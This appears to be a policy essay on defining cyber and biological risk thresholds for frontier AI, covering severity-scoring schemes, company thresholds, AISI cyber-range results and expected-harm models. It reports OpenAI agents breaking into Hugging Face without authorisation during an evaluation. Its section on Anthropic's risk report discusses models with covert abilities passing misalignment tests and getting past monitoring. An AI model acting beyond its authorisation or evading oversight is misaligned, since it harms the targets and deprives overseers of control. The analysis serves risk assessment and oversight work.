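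The method can account for this. Under its rules, expertise or equipment can substitute for time, and evaluators should use the less "expensive" combination. The rules also cover free attack tools that need little expertise. But the ratings evaluators have already issued go stale, since each reflects the tools available at the time. Evaluators still use the method. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, interprets it for devices such as tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours.

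Hardware of that kind may keep its rating for longer. Closely guarded design information, difficult access and several kinds of custom-made equipment together score up to 30 points, enough for the top band without any points for time or expertise. Software that has a public design, that anyone can reach over the internet and that can be attacked with standard equipment gets all its points from time and expertise, the two factors that AI agents reduce most directly.

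The scale also doesn't distinguish among the easiest attacks. A successful attack that costs $50 and takes five hours scores 0, the same as one that costs 50 cents and takes a minute. If agents bring most software attacks down to a day, the scale will no longer show which weaknesses defenders should fix first. The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting, so evaluators could add finer steps at the bottom.

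### When a less skilled attacker lowers the score

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, treats skill in nearly the opposite way. Its risk rating estimates how likely an attack is by averaging eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9. "Skill level" describes the expected attackers, from 1 for no technical skills to 9 for professional penetration skills, so greater skill means a higher risk. "Ease of exploit" runs from 1 (theoretical) through 3 (difficult) and 5 (easy) to 9 (automated tools available). "Ease of discovery" also reaches 9 when automated tools are available.

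Applied to the same weakness, with invented scores that add up to 27 for the other five factors, the method gives these results.

| Attacker | Skill level | Ease of discovery | Ease of exploit | Average of all eight | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5.25 | Medium |
| Layman with an AI agent | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5.75 | Medium |
| Expert with an AI agent | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6.75 | High |

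The layman's lack of skill cancels most of the increase from automation, even though the attack now takes a day instead of a month and far more people can carry it out. OWASP tells users to assume the worst-case attacker, which here is the expert with an agent. For a high-impact weakness, assuming that attacker raises the overall severity from High to Critical. A user who changed the assumed attacker to a "layman with AI" would miss this increase.

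OWASP's contributors have argued about the skill level factor for years. On the OWASP wiki's archived discussion page, one editor tried to end an "edit war" by insisting that skill level means the skill attackers are expected to have, not the skill the attack requires. On the rejected reading, an attack that needs no skill would presumably score 9 and one that needs an expert would score 1. The weakness's score would then rise from 4.25 to 6.75 when the agent arrived, which is much closer to common sense. OWASP now says it will not accept changes to the factor and points readers to more established methods. It also lets organisations change the weights and recommends tuning the scores until they match a team of experts' ratings, though those experts would have to keep their own sense of difficulty up to date.

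### What CVSS leaves out

The best-known severity score for software flaws mostly leaves out the attacker's skill. It is the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) from FIRST, an international association of security teams. Its Base score covers the characteristics of a flaw that stay constant over time and between users. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the Base score measures "Severity, not Risk".

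Most of the Base metrics describe the flaw and its setting: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to do something, and how much damage follows. None measures how long an attack takes or how much experience it requires. Attack Complexity comes closest to measuring effort, because it records whether an attacker has to get past built-in protections. But a flaw with such protections is still rated "high complexity" even if an AI agent gets past them in minutes.

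A flaw would therefore get the same Base score whether the attacker is an expert with a month or a layman with an agent. The score is still correct, but it can't show that attacks have become easier. The separate Threat metrics can, because one of them records whether working attack code exists or attackers already use the flaw. But that metric changes only after someone publishes the code or launches an attack, and AI leaves defenders less time to respond once that happens. An organisation that patches in order of Base score alone gives two equally severe flaws the same priority, even if an agent can exploit only one of them today.

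Some human judgement about difficulty may also remain in the scores themselves. To build version 4, FIRST sorted about 15 million metric combinations into 270 sets, and experts compared the sets to rank them by severity. They did this before AI agents could exploit flaws unaided.

### Rating misuse of a model

A severity score for AI misuse has to rate the help a model gives, because the flaw is in the model's safeguards rather than in a product. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it was working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's refusals), but it gave no criteria. A useful rating would have to compare the model's answer with what people can already get elsewhere. A jailbreak that works every time but produces only what a search engine would find matters less than one that works one time in ten and produces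 work that would take an expert a month.

Other proposals rate the model's role in the whole attack. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic's compliance framework has tiers for AI-enabled cyber attacks, with novelty, persistence and the extent of automation as possible additional criteria. METR has proposed tiers based on benchmark scores and on how reliably an attack works. Jackson and colleagues prefer a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. In their phishing example, the network can include AI's effects on how convincing the messages are and how many are sent. This takes far more work than looking up points in a table, but when attackers' tools improve, an analyst can change one link and keep the rest.

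### Describing the task or describing the person

The companies' cyber thresholds differ in the same way as the severity scores. Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's two levels as capability-based, because they describe what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's as based on uplift and outcomes. The table summarises the wording collected by Anterola and colleagues and by Jackson and colleagues.

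| Company | What the model does | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | None |
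| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Attackers without generative AI |
| Amazon | Helps find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Microsoft, High | Gives meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | A person of low to medium skill |
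| Magic | Makes finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper | A malicious expert |
| Meta | Finds and exploits flaws for much less than criminals charge | Expert teams that would need a month or more |
| Anthropic | No threshold | – |

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. OpenAI has to show that the model can do the task, while Google DeepMind also has to judge whether attackers would do much more damage with it than they could without generative AI.

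Meta's one-month baseline can shrink in the same way as METR's task lengths. If expert teams use AI to find a flaw in a day that used to take them a month, a literal reader could say that the flaw no longer qualifies.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, which is odd for a company with such capable models. Version 2.2 of its policy named sophisticated cyber attacks as a possible serious risk but said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still runs cyber evaluations and can restrict a model for other reasons, but no evaluation result commits it in advance to any safeguard.

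OpenAI's phrase "without human intervention" also refers to people, by requiring their absence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People did the rest, so the campaign would not meet a strict reading of the phrase. But the same staff could run many more operations than before, five times as many if they used to do all the work and now do a fifth of it.

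One clear advantage of task-based wording is that it covers attacks no human attacker wanted. OpenAI had to protect against both malicious users of Astra and unauthorised action by Astra itself. OpenAI's agents had already acted without authorisation when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no malicious user to receive any uplift. OWASP's factors for an attacker's skill and motive don't fit such a case well either.

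### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On August 7, OpenAI first warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might be Critical. It had rated no earlier model above High, according to Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules.

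The finding of September 1 rested on automated tests and experts' assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws, made public between June and August, in V8, a widely used browser component. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an Italian commentary. The drop shows that the perfect score meant little, although Astra still did far better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

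The experts' assessments bear more directly on the threshold. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to fully compromise it, which let Astra run commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded from all this evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released the model two days later with stronger protections.

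An outside test had more mixed results. The security company Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation and published its findings in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest group, "Elite", and Irregular concluded that Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra broke into a browser component in this test with the browser's main protective barrier turned off, whereas in OpenAI's assessment it got past that barrier.

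The two findings can both be true, because "hardened" and "fully hardened" need not mean the same thing. But the first Critical condition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's public evidence covers only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have more evidence that it can't safely publish. Treating the model as Critical was the right decision for a threshold meant to prevent severe harm, but an outsider could not have reached it by applying the threshold's wording to the published results.

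Irregular's figures also show how poorly expected difficulty can predict what is hard for a model. Irregular grouped the challenges by difficulty in advance. Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so a threshold requiring success on "hard" tasks would not have been stricter than one requiring success on "medium" tasks.

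### From apprentice to Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used to describe cyber tasks by the kind of person who could do them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that leading models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Expert-level tasks typically call for more than ten years of experience, and a model completed one for the first time in 2025.

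The expert label did not stay useful much longer. Before April 2025, no model had solved any expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a type of hacking exercise. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of them, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A 73% score still leaves room to compare models by how many challenges they solve, but knowing that a model can do expert-level tasks no longer distinguishes it from others.

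The institute also measures cyber ability in human working time, and its estimates have lagged behind the models. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The February estimate limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, but an attacker can pay for more.

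More telling results have come from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The institute's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps and takes security professionals about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). It had then cleared every range the institute had at the time (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*).

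The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved the range in every completed run without human help, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. According to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer".

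Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network. A model with a 78% success rate would do that about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. However, the conditions favored the model, because its cyber safeguards were off, a setup error gave it extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

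The most important limitation may be the lack of defenders. The AI Security Institute has said that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalise a model for setting off alerts. In Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded at 52% of tasks that involved evading detection, and Sol at 51%. Astra's large gains were in other skills, so a range without defenders may exaggerate how much more dangerous Astra is than Sol to a closely monitored network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre still treated the result as a warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

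### Which wording aged better

Descriptions of tasks have stayed useful longer than descriptions of people. The apprentice and expert labels went from useful to nearly uninformative in about a year. OpenAI could still use its April 2025 definition of Critical to make a decision in September 2026. An uplift threshold would have required OpenAI to estimate what attackers could do without generative AI, when fewer and fewer of them work without it.

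Tasks also go stale, but more slowly and more visibly. Zero Energy once separated Sol from Astra, but its success rates can't separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's framework can't separate later models either, because it has no level above Critical. A new range can replace Zero Energy within months. The framework needs a new threshold, such as success against a defended network, and OpenAI would do better to write it before a model meets it.

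### The price of a successful attack

Cost can still separate models that always succeed. The median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Thesis9 puts the quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50. A simple measure is

cost per successful attack = average cost of an attempt / chance of success.

If $168 were also the average cost per attempt, each success would cost $168 with a model that always succeeded and $1,680 with one that succeeded a tenth of the time. Cost per success lets us compare a cheap, unreliable model with an expensive, reliable one. An expert who charges $100 an hour (an invented rate) and works for 160 hours costs $16,000.

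Cost determines which targets are worth attacking. A criminal who expects to make $1,000 from a small business won't spend $16,000 to break in, but might spend $168. The high cost of expert skill had protected that business. The NCSC's account of recent attacks fits this pattern. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI-assisted attacks have risen since September because AI makes them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. A threshold triggered only by new abilities would miss this kind of rise.

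Magic's threshold uses cost more directly than the others in the table. Besides the tenfold reduction, it covers a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. At $168 each, $1 million buys nearly 6,000 runs like those on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is a simulated company rather than a power grid, but the calculation shows how quickly the budget in a 2024 threshold can become generous.

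The price of computing leaves out much of what an attack costs. With safeguards on, an attacker has to find a way round them or use a weaker open model. Real defenders add the cost of getting caught, because an attacker may have to replace accounts and equipment after each failure. If c is the cost of an attempt, p the chance of success and d the extra loss from a failure, then

cost per successful attack = (c + (1 − p) × d) / p.

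Suppose defenders stop nine attempts in ten and each failure costs the attacker $5,000. With c at $168, a success costs $46,680, almost 280 times as much as on an undefended network. A cost threshold therefore has to state what defences the attacker faced. The cost per success can also help a company estimate how many attacks will happen, which it needs for a threshold based on expected harm.

### Hardened by whom, and when

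Both OpenAI thresholds depend on how well hardened the target is, but neither defines "hardened". In 2023, a hardened system was roughly one that skilled people had protected using the best practice of the time. Defenders now use AI as well. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that major suppliers fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

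If "hardened" means protected to the current standard, a model can stop meeting the threshold without changing. OpenAI is giving defenders access to Astra so that they can find flaws. Suppose they fix every flaw that Astra can find in a set of critical systems. Astra would then fail against those systems and, on a literal reading of the threshold, no longer be Critical. Those systems would be safer from Astra, but a hospital that has not installed the updates would be no safer, and possibly less safe, because published fixes can show attackers where the flaws were.

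A standard fixed at 2025 has the opposite fault. Models would pass it ever more easily, and the result would become a poorer guide to well-maintained systems, though it would remain a fair guide to neglected ones, which are common. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means. It also reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Defenders have to change systems that people depend on without breaking them, while an attacker needs only one method that works.

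OpenAI could deal with much of this problem by testing each model against two dated sets of systems, one with every available update and one as typical organisations run them. Irregular already does part of this, since it tested Astra and Sol on the same snapshot of its challenges. Faster patching would remove much of the danger from a new model that beats only the typical set. If the model also beats the fully updated set, defenders have no patch to install, and safeguards on the model matter much more.

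## Thresholds stated as expected harm

How dangerous a model is depends on how many attacks people or AI agents attempt with it, how often those attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. Comparing the model with an expert covers only the second of these. Expected harm combines all three in one figure. Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds already mention it, but without a number or a method. Anterola and colleagues supply a method. For each kind of attack,

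expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm of a success.

The harm that AI adds is the sum over all kinds of attack with AI, minus the same sum without AI.

A model that doubles the number of attempts raises expected harm as much as one that doubles the chance of success, and a model that does both quadruples it. Expected harm has no top score, so it can't saturate, but the tests used to estimate its inputs can.

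### Stages and alternative routes

Most attacks have several stages. If every stage has to succeed, the probabilities multiply. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 20% chance of success at the first of three stages and a 10% chance at each of the other two. The whole attack then has a 0.2% chance of success (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a model raises the chance at the first stage to 95%, the overall chance rises only to 0.95%, and even perfect help with that stage could not raise it above 1%.

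But 0.95% is still nearly five times the original 0.2% chance. If there were ten attempts a year and each success killed a million people (both numbers are invented), expected deaths would rise from 20,000 to 95,000 a year. Expected harm can therefore be high even when the hard stages keep the probability of success low.

Some stages can succeed in more than one way. An intruder can enter a network through a phishing email or a software flaw, and needs only one to work. If each works 10% of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. If both hard stages in the example have two such routes, the attack with the model's help succeeds 3.4% of the time. An analyst who considered only one route for each hard stage would underestimate the risk by a factor of 3.6.

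Stages can also depend on each other. Suppose one team in ten is good enough to pass both hard stages and the other nine fail both. Each stage has a 10% success rate, and the chance of passing both is also 10%. Multiplying the two rates would wrongly give 1%. To avoid this mistake, Anterola and colleagues define each probability as the chance of passing a stage given success at all the earlier ones. Experts have to keep that condition in mind when they estimate the probabilities.

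### The cost of cyber attacks

For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines spending on security with figures extrapolated to the world from surveys of British businesses and American individuals. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so a threshold based on reported losses would miss most of the harm.

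They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. Two of the ten work like this:

| | Phishing and account theft | Ransomware against large organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 80 million | 50,000 |
| Chance of success without AI | 10% | 50% |
| Harm of a success | $10,000 | $4 million |
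| Yearly harm without AI | $80 billion | $100 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 16 million | 5,000 |
| Chance of success of the extra attempts | 12% | 60% |
| Yearly harm added by AI | $19.2 billion | $12 billion |

All ten kinds together add $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this total for how easily attackers can get the model. "Trusted access" below means access for vetted users only.

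| Who can use the model | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
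| Company staff only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

A capability threshold would give the same result in all five rows, because the model is the same. The calculated harm varies far more with who can use the model than with the tenfold uncertainty about the baseline.

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a limit of $1 billion a year. Public access exceeds the limit whichever baseline they use. Trusted access stays below it, but only because they assume that vetting removes nearly all the risk, cutting low-skill attackers' exposure to a thousandth of the public-access level. If exposure under trusted access were a little over three times what they assume, its central estimate would exceed the limit too. They call the exposure figures "uncited author priors", meaning guesses that nobody has yet checked against data, and suggest using them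 as targets for auditors. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to show that its safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public-access level.

The number of attempts and the success rates are also their own priors, which they chose so that the ten kinds of attack add up to $500 billion. The 60% success rate for ransomware, for example, comes from Mythos Preview completing six of ten runs on a simulated network without defenders. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities of the stages of such an attack, they get 8.4%, and they do not resolve the sevenfold difference. Using the lower figure for both kinds of attack it affects would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion.

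The calculation also assumes that AI adds new attempts without making existing ones more successful. If existing attackers also used the model and reached the same success rates, the two kinds of attack in the first table alone would add about $67 billion instead of $31 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' gains from AI, which would reduce the harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate that even if defenders cancelled all the extra harm from phishing, fraud and other low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain. The finding about public access therefore seems reliable, but the finding about trusted access is little more than a guess about how well vetting works.

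### A trigger that doesn't need the calculation

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network described earlier, using at most 100 million tokens. This trigger doesn't use the dollar figures. They fix the token limit because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into hardened targets.

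To prevent one lucky run from deciding the matter, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model has succeeded at least once, even once in a thousand attempts, so one lucky run is still enough. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, for instance, a model would need three successes in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a figure because any particular number is easier to dispute than "more than zero".

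The trigger also conflicts with the harm estimates. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that never completes the network would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm through public access, about 50 times their limit. If the estimates are taken literally, safeguards would have been needed well before any model finished the network. They argue that the first completions were a real change in capability and justify a trigger whatever the dollar figures are. That is reasonable, but it bases the threshold on a task, with the harm model as background.

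### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks that materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Neither threshold depends on what a novice or expert can do, so neither goes stale when models overtake people.

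However, the $1 billion threshold in California's law applies to a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from high-volume attacks such as phishing and commodity malware. A company could prevent all of those attacks without making a catastrophe any less likely.

The same inputs give a very different result for single incidents. Only two of the ten kinds of attack, both against critical infrastructure or whole countries, do more than $1 billion of damage on average. AI would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of those two kinds a year, or roughly one every 380 years. The true rate of billion-dollar attacks should be higher, because AI would also add a supply-chain attack about every three years, and some of those would exceed $1 billion, though they average $500 million. The estimates for the most damaging attacks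 are very low because Anterola and colleagues assumed that a model like Mythos Preview would give little help with operations that need rare access and long-term stealth. That assumption predates GPT-6 Astra and would need rechecking.

A yearly total of expected harm helps a government decide how much to spend on defence. Frontier safety frameworks focus on the worst outcomes, so a company should report the chance of a very large incident separately.

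The legal thresholds are also much lower than some of the companies' own. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under the laws but fall well short of the thousands of victims in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This difference has limited legal effect for now, because California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for failing to meet a common standard.

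### Why biology gave no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, counting harm in casualties and dividing an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. They don't put in numbers, because nobody can observe any of the three inputs. Almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times, nobody has seen all six stages succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Analysts can use breach reports to correct a wrong cyber estimate, but a wrong biological estimate may never be corrected.

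A record without attacks doesn't narrow the estimate of the attack rate much. Thirty years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any rate up to about one a decade. A record from before AI is also weak evidence of how many people would attempt an attack if AI made it easier.

There is also no biological counterpart to the simulated networks, which test a model on a whole attack. Anterola and colleagues found no test that still distinguishes between models, covers every stage and has been validated by outsiders. Anthropic's uplift trials with experts come closest, but other researchers can't replicate them and they cover only laboratory work.

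Evaluators can still use the stages to decide where to look. Language models help mostly with the stages limited by information, while the hardest stages depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. In the three-stage example, a model could do very well on every knowledge test and still leave the overall chance below 1%. This protection may not last. Anterola and colleagues warn that AI agents that help run laboratory equipment, and software that helps non-experts plan gene editing, could turn physical obstacles into informational ones.

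They describe the threshold they would set if the data existed. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, with a range for each estimate. A Monte Carlo simulation would then draw thousands of combinations from those ranges and calculate the overall chance of success for each. Safeguards would start if, at the 90th percentile of the results, AI at least doubled the chance of success, mainly through the hardest stages. This most naturally means that at least one combination in ten would have to produce a doubling. The rule is cautious. Oddly, it also makes the threshold easier to reach when experts become less certain, because they give wider ranges, but that seems right for a threshold about mass casualties.

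### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Other industries have set limits on risk for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

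Koessler and colleagues don't think AI companies can estimate risk well enough to base decisions directly on those estimates. They recommend that a company first state how much risk it would accept, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions about a particular model. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

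Suppose a company will accept at most one additional successful attack in 1,000 years and expects two attempts a year. The chance that an attempt succeeds may then rise by at most 0.05 percentage points. In the three-stage example, attackers who pass the first stage have a 1% chance of passing both hard stages (0.1 × 0.1), so a model may raise the chance of passing the first stage by at most five percentage points, from 20% to 25%. A model crosses the company's capability threshold if it gets attackers through the first stage more than 25% of the time.

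The 25% threshold is very sensitive to the other estimates. It rises to 40% if the chance of success at each hard stage is 5% instead of 10%, and falls to 20.5% if attackers make 20 attempts a year instead of two. A company that uses this approach should therefore recalculate its capability threshold whenever the number of attempts or the difficulty of another stage changes, an adjustment that a fixed comparison with a novice or expert leaves out.

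The non-profit SaferAI has a more detailed procedure for such risk models, which Anterola and colleagues follow. It has six steps:

1. Define the scenarios: who attacks whom, and how.
2. Build a model of each scenario.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators, such as test scores, that track the relevant capability.
5. Estimate how much AI raises each input.
6. Combine the results into an overall estimate of risk.

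The fourth and fifth steps are the hard ones, because someone has to judge how a higher test score changes an attacker's chances of success. SaferAI uses panels of experts who revise their estimates over several rounds, along with language models that simulate experts. Simulated experts cost less than human ones, but they may share the blind spots of the models being assessed.

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a model is ready, that its risk is acceptable. The company then has an incentive to underestimate the risk, since a low enough estimate will meet any limit. They also argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because it involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much to spend on safety. Most of the people an attack could harm have no say in an AI company's decisions.

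### An argument in place of a trigger

In its policy, Anthropic now asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is under control. For known chemical and biological weapons, it asks them to show "no significant increase in likelihood" of catastrophic harm by individuals or small groups, according to the April 2026 wording quoted by Anterola and colleagues. The policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would count.

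A developer can keep meeting this requirement with new evidence after its old tests saturate. The developer also has to show that the risk is low, instead of waiting for someone else to show that it is high. But the text does not define "significant", and "increase" still needs a baseline. The requirement works only if someone is able and willing to tell the developer that its argument has failed.

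Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long argument of this kind about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The first of its eight numbered claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Two others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. As with the stages of an attack, harm requires both of these two claims to fail, but the failures are not independent. A model good enough at hiding could pass the tests for misalignment and also get past the monitoring meant to limit the damage. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes.

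Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could read Anthropic's internal version of the report but had no other evidence, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept their conclusions.

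Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version only also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

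An outside reader with this much access could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, but not whether Anthropic had left out evidence that pointed the other way. A member of the public could not properly check even whether the conclusion followed, because the public version omitted some of the most unfavourable evidence. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing, the model's limited ability, also gets weaker with every release. An argument that risk is low because ability is limited is a capability threshold in another form, but it doesn't state the level of ability at which it stops holding.

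METR had more access when it assessed a different section of the same report, on AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, draws on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. Anthropic had concluded that those models had not crossed its early warning threshold, but METR finds it plausible that they already had.

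The two findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Anthropic and METR agreed about the present risk but disagreed about how close the danger was. A company relying only on an argument about present risk would have missed that disagreement, which the threshold brought out. A fixed trigger and an argument are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

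METR had judged the February report similarly, accepting its conclusion about automated research but finding the support inadequate. When a company reaches the right conclusion about risk from a poor argument, the next model may make the conclusion false without making the argument look any worse. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of auditing safety claims is premature while the claims are so hard to test.

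### Does this escape the human baseline?

Critics can fairly object that expected-harm thresholds still depend on the comparisons with people they were supposed to replace. The formula subtracts the harm expected in a world without AI, which becomes harder to observe every year. For example, if the surveys behind the $500 billion estimate include crimes that involved AI, the calculation counts those crimes as harm that would happen without it. Where data are missing, human experts estimate the chance of success, although their forecasts can be poor and models now outscore many experts. Before the laboratory trial described earlier, a panel predicted that nearly twice as many novices would succeed without AI as actually did. If a panel overestimates the chance of success at each of an attack's six stages by a factor of two, its estimate for the whole attack is 64 times too high.

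The objection is right about the inputs, but it overstates how much the result depends on them. An error that affects both sides equally cancels out in a ratio. If the panel's estimates are 64 times too high both with and without AI, the panel still correctly finds that AI doubles the chance of success, though its estimate of the added deaths is 64 times too high. A ratio is therefore safer than a total when the inputs are weak, provided that the same people estimate both sides in the same way.

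Some decisions don't require a comparison with a world without AI. Aviation regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic failure without estimating how many people would die in a world without aircraft. A government could likewise limit the total expected harm from AI-assisted attacks. A single developer still needs a comparison to work out its share of that harm, but it can compare against the current world, which researchers can observe.

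In a harm model, people supply some of the estimates but are not the unit of measurement, as they are in an expert-parity threshold. If AI agents start attacking on their own, an analyst can add their attempts to the total, whereas a threshold based on uplift to novices doesn't count them. When experts estimate something observable, such as next year's ransomware losses, anyone can later check their estimates and give more weight to the most accurate experts.

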